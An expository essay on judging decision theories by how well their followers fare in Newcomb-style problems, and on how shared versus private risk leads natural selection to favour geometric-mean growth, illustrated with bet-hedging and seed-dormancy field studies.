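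Greene thus measures success by the average payout. He mentions minimax regret, which someone might accept when they don't know the probabilities, but says they should maximise expected utility when they do. He doesn't argue against risk-weighted or worst-case rules in any more detail, and he doesn't discuss biological fitness. This leaves a gap in his case for one-boxing, because maximin still ranks two-boxing theories first even if we vary whole theories. His case therefore depends on scoring theories by their average payout as well as on the experiment.

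The choice of experiment matters in other problems too. Suppose Death predicts which of two cities you will visit and waits for you there. If Death is almost always right, nearly everyone dies, whatever theory they follow. Now suppose you can pay $1 to let a coin choose the city, and Death can't predict the coin. Half of those who pay survive, so theories that recommend paying score better on Greene's measure. Paying is less clearly better when we compare acts, because going to a city has the same effects whether or not a coin chose it, apart from the lost dollar.

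Greene examines three existing theories that aim at this kind of success, and finds problems with each:

- David Gauthier proposed that people should act on the plan that it would have been best to adopt earlier, but he didn't say how much earlier. A plan made after the prediction would be to take both boxes.
- Edward McClennen's "resolute choosers" carry out plans they have already made. This doesn't help someone who first hears about the predictor when the boxes are already full or empty.
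- Christopher Meacham's followers do what they would have bound themselves to do before they had any evidence. But if they consider only causes, the best plan depends on whether the prediction has already happened, and it's hard to say how likely that is for someone with no evidence at all.

### A mixture of problems

Greene's other basic test is a medical case in which an inherited condition makes people more likely both to seek a certain pleasure and to fall ill. The pleasure is worth $1,000 and does no harm, while the illness costs $100,000. Half the general population indulges. Of those who indulge, 20 percent fall ill, compared with 10 percent of those who abstain.

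An evidential theorist who relies on these figures values abstaining at −$10,000 and indulging at $1,000 − $20,000 = −$19,000, so she abstains. But a person's decision theory has no effect on who inherits the condition, so about 15 percent of each theory's followers will fall ill. Evidential theorists will therefore average −$15,000, which is $1,000 worse than the −$14,000 average for causal theorists, who indulge.

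Now suppose a fraction *q* of all problems are Newcomb problems and the rest are medical cases. We can compare the evidential and causal theories with a third, which we'll call the selective theory. Its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem but don't abstain in the medical case. The illness costs every group the same on average, so we can leave it out. The averages per problem are

- evidential: 990,000*q*
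- causal: 11,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)
- selective: 990,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*).

| Share of Newcomb problems | Evidential | Causal | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $990 | $1,010 | $1,989 |
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 | $1,100 | $10,890 |
| 1 in 2 | $495,000 | $6,000 | $495,500 |

The evidential theory has a higher average than the causal one when more than one problem in 980 is a Newcomb problem. This threshold depends on the stakes. If the pleasure were worth $979,000 and the illness cost $10 million, evidential theorists would still abstain, but the threshold would rise to half of all problems. The selective theory has the highest average in every mixture that contains both kinds of problem.

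Other rules give different rankings. Suppose we rank the theories by their average results within each kind of problem, then combine these rankings by a vote that weights each kind by how common it is. The causal theory then beats the evidential theory as long as fewer than half the problems are Newcomb problems, because the size of the $1 million prize doesn't affect the vote. The selective theory still comes first, since it ties with each rival in one kind of problem and beats it in the other.

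We can also draw one problem at random, with *q* at 1 in 100, and apply Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². Counting only the money and the pleasure, the selective theory scores about 1,098, the causal theory 1,000 and the evidential theory 98. The evidential theory's average was nine times the causal theory's, but it came entirely from a prize that its followers win less than 1 percent of the time. Maximin ranks the causal theory first, because its followers always get at least $1,000. But if we count the illness too, the causal and selective theories tie, because the worst result for both is −$99,000.

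The evidential theory's poor result in the medical case depends on its followers abstaining, and some of its defenders argue that they wouldn't. They say that a person who notices a desire for the pleasure already has the bad news, and abstaining can't change what that desire indicates about her health. The figures above suggest a similar reply. If every evidential theorist abstains, including those with the condition, 15 percent of the abstainers in this group fall ill instead of 10 percent. An evidential theorist who used her own group's figures would have no reason to abstain. If she indulged, her theory would tie with the selective theory in this mixture, and we would need the problem with two transparent boxes to separate them.

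### Who chooses the problems?

An evaluator who wanted to match real life might set *q* near zero. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of the evidential theory, has written that no real person has faced Newcomb's problem or ever will. Neal thinks a real version is feasible, although unlikely for practical, ethical and financial reasons. He also denies that voting and the Prisoner's Dilemma, which some philosophers treat as everyday examples, have the structure of Newcomb's problem. But a low *q* doesn't settle the ranking by itself, because the selective theory gains $979,000 over the causal theory each time the problem occurs and loses nothing in the medical cases.

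Greene accepts that scores depend on which problems we study, and he suspects that no theory is best in all of them. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know which theory is rational regardless of the problem, but much less so for someone who knows what problems an agent will face.

The starting point of the experiment also matters. If the predictor made its prediction before you were born, your decision theory can't have affected it. Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. An evaluator comparing designs for agents might want to test what produced the agent.

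We could also choose problems that reward a theory directly. In the forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. Irrational people do better, but this doesn't show that they choose well. Greene's condition of theory-extensionality rules out, for example, problems in which a demon kills all causal theorists. He compares such problems to a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the drug.

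*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a rule that makes people choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make this rule look excellent by rewarding only the people who follow it, which Yudkowsky and Soares agree would be unfair. Some causal theorists think Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because Newcomb's predictor responds to what people will choose, not to how they reach their choice. A two-boxer who follows causal decision theory and one who decides by tossing a coin get the same treatment if the predictor foresees both choices.

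This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude every problem designed to make one theory lose. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build such a problem against any theory X. There are again two boxes, but you must take exactly one. You know that the transparent box holds $1,000, and that the opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and otherwise holds $2,000.

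The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if X tells its followers to take the transparent box, and nothing if X tells them to take the opaque box or permits both choices. Whenever X recommends one box, people who take the other get $1,000 more than those who follow X. If X permits both choices, a theory that always takes the transparent box does at least as well as X. The person who sets up the boxes doesn't need to know which theory anyone follows, and everyone chooses between the same two boxes with the same contents.

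Skalse considers the reply that followers of X and of other theories don't face the same problem, because they know their own theories and so have different evidence about what they will do. But evidential and causal theorists in Newcomb's problem can also predict their own choices, and so have different beliefs about what is in the box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, comparing the two theorists' wealth in Newcomb's problem is unfair too.

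The selective theory therefore scores high partly because the mixture contains no problem designed to penalize it. Suppose we add problems of Skalse's kind in which selective theorists get $1,000 and causal theorists get $2,000. The causal theory will have the higher average if there are more than 979 of these for every Newcomb problem. An evaluator has little reason to expect such a mixture, but it would satisfy Greene's condition.

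### Does doing well show that an agent chose well?

Wells accepts that wealth can be evidence of rationality if everyone has had the same opportunities, and he uses this to argue against the evidential theory. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and you can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is obviously better. There is also a light, and a predictor who has predicted whether you will pay. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects you not to pay. It is off if the box contains the bill and the predictor expects you to pay. Otherwise, another coin toss determines whether the light is on.

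Suppose the predictor is perfect and you see that the light is on. If you pay, the predictor must have expected it, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque. Paying is therefore conclusive evidence that you will gain $3,000. If you take the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill, and your average gain is about $2,667. So an evidential theorist pays. She also pays if the light is off, because she then loses about $3,667 on average instead of a certain $4,000.

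She can foresee all this, and before she looks at the light she hopes to take the box for free. She will therefore give up $2,000 to avoid looking, then take the box for free, and lose $1,000 overall on average. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin flip determined what was in the box before the predictor acted, so neither theorist had better luck than the other.

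Ahmed replies that the two aren't in the same position at the start, because each knows how she will choose later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, so Ahmed's reply would also defend causal theorists against the original taunt.

Weatherson adds a case that doesn't depend on this difference. After seeing how a coin landed, you say "up" or "down". A demon, who can't see the coin but has already predicted your strategy, then guesses which way it landed.

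| Coin and your choice | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, down | 44 | 0 |

On heads, everyone says "up". On tails, an evidential theorist says "down", because the demon has probably predicted this and will guess correctly, which gives her 44. But her choices always reveal how the coin landed, so she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

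Causal theorists disagree about cases like this. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory compares how much each option would gain over the other under each prediction. On tails, "up" would gain 12 if the demon had predicted "up", and "down" would gain 4 if it had predicted "down". Gallow's followers therefore say "up" both times, the demon has to guess at random, and they average 127.

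If the prize of 400 were cut to less than 60, the evidential theorists would average more, even though you can win that prize only on heads, where both theories recommend the same thing. Weatherson concludes that the average measures which theory it would have been best to adopt from the start, and that evidential theorists can't consistently use it to criticise a rival account of what to choose now. This is a good objection to using the taunt as an argument about rational choice, but not to using the average to evaluate which theory to adopt from the start.

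Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests a score that causal theorists could use instead. It counts only the wealth a choice adds, which is what you get minus what the other option would have given you in the same circumstances. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores $1,000 and taking one box scores −$1,000. The million doesn't affect either score, because whether it was in the box was settled before you chose. Like regret, this score compares each result with an alternative in the same environment, but it uses the average difference instead of the largest.

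In one of Gallow's examples, envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor expected you to take Y, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time. People who take X get $10 on average. Y would have given them $20, so their choice costs them $10. People who take Y get $20. X would have given them $90 on average, so their choice costs them $70. On Gallow's score, taking X is better, even though people who take it get half as much money on average. That may be the right way to grade a single choice by someone who can't change the prediction. But a parent who knew that a child would grow up to face a long series of these envelopes, and who cared only about the money, should teach the child to take Y.

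## Two lotteries over offspring: when selection departs from the average

So far, each agent has been a single chooser. Biologists compare types of organism, each with many members, and a type's success depends on whether its members all have bad luck at the same time. A harsh winter can kill most of a population at once, while predators usually catch animals one at a time. We'll call the first a *shared* risk and the second a *private* risk, which economists call aggregate and idiosyncratic risk.

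In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, Robson (1996) showed that this difference can lead selection to favour an option that looks worse to every individual. Okasha (2011) explains the result in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* with two lotteries over offspring. Suppose that organisms live for one year, reproduce asexually and pass their type on to all their offspring.

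- **Shared-risk type:** one coin toss a year settles the matter for everyone. Either every member leaves 9 offspring or every member leaves 1.
- **Private-risk type:** each member has its own coin toss, and leaves either 8.5 offspring or 1.

For an individual, the shared-risk lottery stochastically dominates the other. Both guarantee at least 1 offspring and give an even chance of at least 8.5, but only the shared-risk lottery gives any chance of 9. It therefore has higher expected utility as long as more offspring are always better.

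But the private-risk type takes over. In a large population, about half its members are lucky each year, so its numbers multiply by (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 every year. The shared-risk type multiplies by 9 in good years and by 1 in bad ones. After one good year and one bad year, the shared-risk type has grown 9-fold and the private-risk type about 22.6-fold.

The shared-risk type still has more descendants on average. After ten years, the average is 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million per founder, compared with 5.8 million for the private-risk type. But this average comes mostly from rare cases with unusually many good years. The shared-risk type is ahead after ten years only if at least eight of them were good, which happens about 5.5 percent of the time. To be ahead after a hundred years, it needs at least 71 good ones, which has a probability of about one in 62,000.

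### From yearly growth to the geometric mean

Suppose a type starts with N₀ members and multiplies by W₁ in the first year, W₂ in the second, and so on. After *t* years it has

Nₜ = N₀ · W₁ · W₂ · … · Wₜ

members. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

(1/t) · log(Nₜ/N₀) = (log W₁ + log W₂ + … + log Wₜ)/t.

The right-hand side is an ordinary average, so by the law of large numbers it approaches the expected value of log W if the years are independent and the odds stay the same. The type's growth factor per year therefore approaches the *geometric mean* of W, which we get by raising each possible W to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. For the shared-risk type, this is 9^½ × 1^½ = 3.

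When a type faces both kinds of risk, we average over them separately. Let r(E) be the average number of offspring that members of the type leave in environment E. Private luck affects only this average, because in a large population the lucky and unlucky members balance out. Shared luck determines which environment the whole type meets. The type with the highest value of

p(E₁)·log r(E₁) + p(E₂)·log r(E₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·log r(Eₙ)

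grows fastest in the long run. Robson and the biologist John McNamara both worked with this criterion.

An individual with an even chance of 9 offspring or 1 could belong to any of these three types:

| How the risk is divided | Average in good years | Average in bad years | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Partly shared | 7 | 3 | 4.58 |
| All private | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the middle row, three quarters of the members leave 9 offspring in good years, and one quarter do in bad years. The individual's chances are the same in every row, so any rule that depends only on those chances must give every row the same score.

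Selection favours the choices that maximise an organism's expected number of offspring if all risk is private, and the expected logarithm of that number if all risk is shared. Okasha notes that some writers have seen the shared-risk result as an evolutionary basis for Daniel Bernoulli's proposal of logarithmic utility for money. But when some risk is private and some is shared, in general no utility function of the organism's own number of offspring yields the choices that selection favours.

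Suppose the results in our table of three agents are numbers of offspring, and each environment is a kind of year that all the organisms share. The geometric means are 5 for A, about 2.14 for B and 0 for C. C does better than A in three years out of four, but it dies out the first time environment 4 comes up. If each organism met its own environment instead, the types would grow by their averages, and the ranking would be B, A, C.

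These long-run results apply to large populations that can keep growing. *On geometric mean fitness*, a reply to a critique of the measure, gives two reasons for caution. When a shortage of places to live keeps the population small, the chance that a rare type eventually takes over can be a better guide to its success than geometric mean fitness. Even in a large population, the type with the higher growth rate can spend a long time close to extinction before it takes over.

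### Gillespie's discount for variance

In the 1970s, the geneticist John Gillespie found approximations that show how much variation costs a type. If all the risk is shared and the population is infinite, selection favours the type with the higher value of

mean − variance/2.

If all the risk is private and the population has N members, the formula is

mean − variance/N.

A variance of 0.5 therefore lowers a type's fitness by 0.25 if the risk is shared, but by only 0.0005 if the risk is private and the population has a thousand members.

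The first formula relies on the average number of offspring being close to 1. For example, a type that multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, so the formula gives 0.995, which is correct to three decimal places. But our shared-risk type has a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so the formula gives 5 − 8 = −3, which is impossible for a growth factor.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives a version that doesn't need a mean near 1, which is mean − variance/(2 × mean). It comes from approximating the logarithm near the mean, μ:

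log W ≈ log μ + (W − μ)/μ − (W − μ)²/(2μ²).

On average, the middle term is zero and the last is the variance divided by 2μ². Converting the logarithm back into a growth factor gives Frank's version. For the shared-risk type, it gives 5 − 16/10 = 3.4, which is possible but well above the true value of 3. The approximation is good only when the variance is small relative to the mean, so for large swings we should calculate the geometric mean itself.

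Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, joined Gillespie's two formulas into one. Let ρ be the correlation between the numbers of offspring of two random members of a type in the same generation. The score is then

mean − ρ · variance/2 − (1 − ρ) · variance/N.

Schreiber derived this from the probability that the descendants of a single mutant eventually take over a population. In his example, each organism experiences either dry or wet conditions, with equal probability. One type specialises in dry conditions, another specialises in wet ones, and a third is made up of one quarter dry specialists and three quarters wet specialists. He scales offspring numbers so that the best result is 1.

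| Type | Dry | Wet | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry specialist | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 0.742 |
| Wet specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Mixed | 0.7 | 0.8875 | 0.794 | 0.788 |

Selection favours the wet specialist if each organism's conditions are independent of the others', and the mixed type if all organisms have the same weather. The mixed type has a slightly lower average but steadier growth, a trade-off biologists call *bet-hedging*. In a population of 500, selection starts to favour the mixed type when the correlation between two organisms' conditions reaches about 0.4. Smaller populations need a higher correlation, because the wet specialist's lower variance within each generation matters more in them.

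### Distorted probabilities and relative output

McNamara found another way to describe the best type. Okasha explains that we can score types by a weighted average of their results, with weights that differ from the true probabilities. Each weight is the environment's probability divided by the population's average output there, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Environments that are bad for the population get more weight than their probability, and good ones get less.

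Suppose half the population is the shared-risk type and half is the private-risk type. Average output is (9 + 4.75)/2 = 6.875 in good years and (1 + 4.75)/2 = 2.875 in bad ones. Good years then get a weight of about 0.29 and bad years about 0.71. The shared-risk type scores 3.36, and the private-risk type scores 4.75.

Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the worse result in each individual's lottery gets a weight of 3/4, which is close to 0.71. But Buchak's weights depend on how each agent's own results rank, so a private-risk individual's bad result gets the extra weight even in a good year. The rule therefore ranks the types in the wrong order, scoring the shared-risk type's individual lottery at 3 and the private-risk type's at 2.875. McNamara's weights are attached to years and are the same for every type, so they penalise only bad luck that the population shares.

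We can also leave the probabilities alone and divide the results instead. Each organism's result is then its *relative output*, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average that year. Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, and the biologist Alan Grafen used this idea to answer Robson. An organism whose utility is its relative output can maximise expected utility and still make the choice that selection favours. In the evenly split population, the expected relative outputs are

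private-risk: ½ × 4.75/6.875 + ½ × 4.75/2.875 ≈ 1.17

shared-risk: ½ × 9/6.875 + ½ × 1/2.875 ≈ 0.83.

The shared-risk lottery no longer dominates the private-risk one. Members of the shared-risk type do well only when the whole population does, so they never leave more than 1.31 times the average number of offspring. A lucky member of the private-risk type leaves 8.5 offspring even in a bad year, almost three times the average.

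However, these scores depend on how common each type is.

| Shared-risk type's share of the population | Its expected relative output | Private-risk type's |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 7.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Close to 100% | 1.00 | 2.64 |

When the shared-risk type is very rare, it has the higher expected relative output. Its share of the population nearly doubles in a good year and falls by almost four fifths in a bad one, an average gain of 5 percent. But after one good year and one bad year, it has only 40 percent of its original share. Frank describes the same pattern in a simple genetic model, where the advantage of rare types isn't enough to keep both types in the population.

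Ranking agents by expected relative output can be misleading. If our three agents, A, B and C, are equally common and share each year's environment, their expected relative outputs are 1.08, 0.79 and 1.13. C ranks first, although it is certain to die out eventually. Expected relative output measures the average change over one generation, and C's extinction counts for no more in that average than any other bad year.

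The Curry-Grafen reply therefore works only if an organism's output is measured relative to the right population. If every organism can choose either of Robson's lotteries, the population grows fastest when about 7.5 percent choose the shared-risk one. At exactly that proportion, both lotteries have the same expected relative output, so no organism can raise its own by switching. This restores expected utility, but each organism's utility depends on what the others choose.

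### Is evolution closer to non-expected utility?

Okasha argues that evolution has a closer link to theories that reject expected utility than to expected utility. One of his reasons is that biology has its own version of Allais's distinction between valuing extra money less and disliking risk. Suppose an animal can forage where it always finds 5 units of food, or where it finds 9 or 1 with equal probability. If each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, the steady option gives more offspring on average. But even if offspring are proportional to food, the steady option wins when all the risky foragers have their bad years together, because over the long run the steady foragers multiply by 5 a year and the risky ones by 3.

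He also points out that McNamara's score has the same form as the scores in many non-expected-utility theories, which average utilities using weights other than the probabilities. He cites experiments in which rats violated the independence axiom much as people do.

Okasha accepts that relative output makes the two theories agree. But an organism would need to know how many offspring everyone else was having, which is probably impossible for most species. Evolution may have managed only to produce creatures that care about their own offspring, or about things like food and sex that lead to offspring. He thinks such creatures would probably violate expected utility.

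This is a good argument about an individual's choices among lotteries over its own offspring, but it supports the existing rivals to expected utility less than it seems to. Buchak's theory, like other rank-dependent theories with strictly increasing weights, rules out preferring a dominated lottery, but selection favours that preference in Robson's example. The rats' choices also don't show that shared risk caused the violations. Okasha himself leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular violations economists have found in people.

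The argument is even weaker for an evaluator who scores types. A type's result each year is its growth factor, so the private-risk type gets 4.75 for certain and the shared-risk type gets either 9 or 1. Neither dominates the other, and ranking them by expected log growth is ordinary expected utility with logarithmic utility. The conflict appears only when we try to derive the type's score from one member's chances.

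The result also depends on how the model treats time. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models births and deaths as happening continuously, and separates environmental changes that alter birth and death rates from disasters that cut the population all at once. The part of the organism's utility that covers changes in these rates has the ordinary expected-utility form.

### A population with mixed attitudes to risk

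In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) consider a population whose members have different attitudes to risk. Suppose each organism can either leave 1 offspring for certain or take a risk. Good and bad years are equally likely, and every organism that takes the risk leaves 4 offspring in a good year and 0.25 on average in a bad one.

If everyone plays safe, the growth factor is 1. If everyone takes the risk, it is √(4 × 0.25), which is also 1. But if half take the risk, the population multiplies by 2.5 in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, and its growth factor is √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25.

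No organism can take half a risk, so something has to divide the organisms between the two options. Each could toss its own coin, but then it would prefer the coin toss to either option, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. The coins also have to be separate, because if one coin decided for everyone, the growth factor would be back to 1.

Heller and Nehama's solution is for the same genes to produce some cautious organisms and some bold ones. The two groups aren't rival types, so it doesn't matter which does better in a particular year. They prove that growth is highest under these conditions:

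- Nobody takes the risk if the safe option is at least as good as the risky option's average.
- Everybody takes it if the safe option is no better than the risky option's *harmonic mean*, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/x over the possible results x.
- Between these limits, some take it and some don't.

The boldest member of the best population values a risky option at its average, and the most cautious member values it at its harmonic mean. In the example, the average is 2.125 and the harmonic mean is about 0.47, so a safe option of 1 falls between them.

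Members in between can violate the independence axiom. The median member ranks a certain 3 above a lottery that gives 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 20 otherwise. But if a coin toss decides whether each option is replaced with an even chance of 10 or 15, the median member scores the first combination at about 6.04 and the second at about 6.19, which reverses the ranking.

However, a population of expected-utility maximisers can do almost as well. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million randomly generated choices and measured how far each population fell short of the best possible growth factor.

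| Population | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Everyone values risks at their average | 7.7% |
| Everyone values risks at their harmonic mean | 7.6% |
| Everyone has logarithmic utility | 2.1% |
| Expected-utility maximisers, evenly spread from the first attitude to the second | 0.14% |

They suggest that the remaining 0.14 percent may not be worth the extra brainpower needed for more complicated preferences, though they have no formal model of how much would be needed. They also cite a life insurance study that estimated that about 80 percent of people have attitudes to risk in this range. That study measured attitudes to money, so it is only indirect evidence about offspring.

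These results weaken Okasha's conclusion but don't refute it. Heller and Nehama assume that all members are indifferent to private risk and differ only in how they treat shared risk. An organism that behaves this way must be able to tell the two kinds of risk apart, and it isn't simply maximising the expected utility of its own offspring. The model also allows only one risky option at a time.

### The geometric mean as a general rule

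The forum post *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* considers ranking all options, not just those involving offspring, by the geometric mean of their utilities, where utility means how good an outcome is.

The best argument for this comes from repeated gambles. Suppose a coin toss multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. On average you gain 5 percent a toss, but the geometric mean of the two multipliers is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. After fifty heads and fifty tails, you have about half a percent of what you started with. Many professional gamblers and investors choose their stakes by the *Kelly criterion*, which maximises the geometric mean of their wealth.

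The rule also makes some extreme gambles less attractive. Suppose there is no life elsewhere, and someone offers a 51 percent chance of creating a second populated Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying this one. If two Earths are twice as good as one, an agent that maximizes expected utility would accept, but one that maximizes the geometric mean would refuse, because losing everything has a utility of 0. Using the geometric mean also makes people less willing to pay for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and no prize is large enough if the price is everything they have.

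But the argument from growth is about wealth, and expected utility can handle that by using the logarithm of wealth as utility. Taking the geometric mean of utilities goes further and conflicts with the usual way of measuring them. As we saw, a guaranteed 5 in our table is as good as a one-in-five chance of 21 with 1 otherwise. The geometric mean of that gamble is only 1.84, so an evaluator who used it would contradict the preferences from which the utilities were derived.

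The rule also requires a true zero. There is one for offspring and for money, but usually not for utility. Adding the same amount to every result in our table changes the ranking:

| Added to every result | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.14 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 6 | 3.64 | 4.30 | A, C, B |
| 100 | 105 | 105.7 | 104.5 | B, A, C |

If some outcomes are worse than nothing, their utilities are negative and the geometric mean may not exist. Even with a true zero, the ranking of options can depend on things none of them affects. If the welfare of distant aliens counts, we might have to find out how many there are before making a decision that affects only people on Earth. The post's author finds this less absurd than critics do, because a risk to ten people seems more serious when they are the last ten alive.

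Any chance of a zero-utility outcome, however small, also makes the whole score zero, so an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of total failure ties with an agent that always fails. This violates the continuity axiom. We could rank agents first by their probability of a zero and then by the geometric mean of their other results, but that is a lexical rule, with the drawbacks already described.

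The ordinary average is the right score for gambles that happen side by side. If a very large number of people each toss the coin above once and share the proceeds, everyone almost certainly ends up about 5 percent richer. People who refused the gamble because of its geometric mean would miss that gain.

The post also has an example much like Robson's, in which only a thousand people are left on Earth. One option gives a 51 percent chance that they all survive and a 49 percent chance that they all die. The other saves 500 of them, chosen at random. Each person is slightly more likely to survive under the first option, so they would all vote for it if they cared only about themselves. The geometric mean of the number of survivors is higher under the second. But an evaluator can justify preferring the second option without using the geometric mean. If humanity's survival is worth more than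 about 20 lives on top of the people saved, the second option also has the higher ordinary average value.

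## Seeds that wait: testing which score predicts what organisms do

An annual plant grows, sets seed and dies within a year. In a desert, one dry winter can kill every seedling in a valley, so the plants there largely share the risk of drought. But many desert annuals have a reserve of some seeds that stay dormant in the soil even when there is enough rain to germinate. Biologists have used these plants to test whether the geometric mean predicts organisms' behavior better than the ordinary average does.

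### Cohen's model

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year for its population to grow fastest in the long run. Seeds that germinate produce new seeds, in numbers that depend on the year, while the rest stay in the soil, where they may die.

Suppose a fraction G of the seeds germinates each year, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability *s*. A germinating seed leaves Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and good years have probability P. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, write the type's long-run growth factor as

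W = [s(1 − G) + YG]^P × [s(1 − G)]^(1 − P).

The first bracket is the growth factor in a good year and the second is the growth factor in a bad one, so W is the geometric mean from Robson's problem.

Suppose dormant seeds always survive, a germinating seed leaves 5 seeds in a good year, and good and bad years are equally likely.

| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
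|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 1.22 |
| 3/8 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.125 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is highest when every seed germinates, but a type that does this dies out in the first bad year. After ten years it has an average of about 9,500 seeds for each one it started with, all from the one case in 1,024 in which every year was good. In every other case the type is extinct. *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) shows more generally that the expected size of a population can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one.

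To find the best fraction, consider letting slightly more seeds germinate. This raises the logarithm of the growth factor in good years and lowers it in bad ones. At the best fraction, the gain and the loss, each weighted by its probability, are equal, which gives

G = (PY − s)/(Y − s).

In our example, this is (2.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/8. If Y is very large, the best fraction is close to P, so a plant that has good years 40 percent of the time should germinate about 40 percent of its seeds.

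Other scoring rules favour other fractions. In the next table, we apply each rule to a type's yearly growth factors in the same example.

| Rule | Best fraction | Its long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1 | 0 |
| Minimax regret, comparing all fractions | 4/5 | 0.92 |
| Average square root | 3/4 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 3/8 | 1.25 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 |

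Buchak's rule favours full germination here, despite its caution. Each extra germinating seed changes the score by the same amount, so whatever the risk function, the best choice is for all the seeds to germinate or none, except in ties. Maximin favours a type that never germinates, which lasts forever only because we assumed that dormant seeds never die. In real soil they do die, and Rees (1994) points out that such a type would die out too.

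Keeping some seeds dormant also scores best under minimax regret and the average square root. Dormancy alone is therefore weak evidence for the geometric mean, and a good test has to measure how many seeds stay dormant.

### Hedging and reading the weather

Delayed germination is bet-hedging if it lowers the arithmetic mean of growth in exchange for making growth steadier. In our example, cutting the germination fraction from 1 to 3/8 lowers the arithmetic mean from 2.5 to 1.56 and raises the geometric mean from 0 to 1.25.

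However, a seed can wait because it has information about the year ahead. If our seeds could tell good years from bad ones and germinated only in good ones, they would multiply by 5 in good years and by 1 in bad ones. Their arithmetic mean would be 3 and their geometric mean 2.24, both higher than if any fixed fraction germinated each year. These seeds do better on both scores, so finding them in nature wouldn't help us choose between the scores.

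Some plants come close to this. In many species that grow back from seed after a fire, the seeds respond to heat or smoke and the seedlings come up together. Pausas (2022) argues that selection in these species does not favour spreading germination over many years. A plant can also combine hedging with germinating at favourable times. In *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable study how 12 desert species do this.

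### Field tests

Clauss and Venable tested the model on *Plantago insularis*, a small plant that grows in the winter rains of the Sonoran and Mohave Deserts. They used rainfall records from 12 places to estimate how often each had a good winter. A good winter needed a month with more than 17 mm of rain for germination, followed by months with more than 24 mm and 30 mm for growth. They excluded winters too dry for germination from the prediction, because a seed's strategy makes no difference in them.

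They then counted seedlings and dormant seeds at four of these places over four winters.

| Place | Predicted fraction | Observed average | Lowest and highest winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 10% | 29% | 0%, 97% |
| Gila Bend | 56% | 48% | 6%, 89% |
| Organ Pipe | 63% | 68% | 53%, 81% |
| Florence | 78% | 68% | 54%, 84% |

Germination was lower on average in the drier places, as the model predicts. The predictions assume that a germinating seed leaves 100 seeds in a good year. A seed that germinates at Sentinel would then leave 11 on average, compared with 1 if it stays dormant. Maximising the arithmetic mean would therefore require every seed to germinate, even at Sentinel.

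But the match at Sentinel is worse than it looks. Two of the four winters were too dry to count, with less than 10 mm of rain in total. In the other two, 18 percent and 97 percent of the seeds germinated. That averages about 58 percent, while the prediction was 10 percent. Two winters are too few to estimate an average, but they give little support to the prediction.

The seeds also didn't have a fixed germination fraction. Clauss and Venable grew seeds from several places under the same conditions and found that germination depended on the water supply and the date. Seeds from the drier places could germinate in less favourable conditions. The low fractions in the driest places therefore came partly from the weather during germination, not from a lower tendency to germinate.

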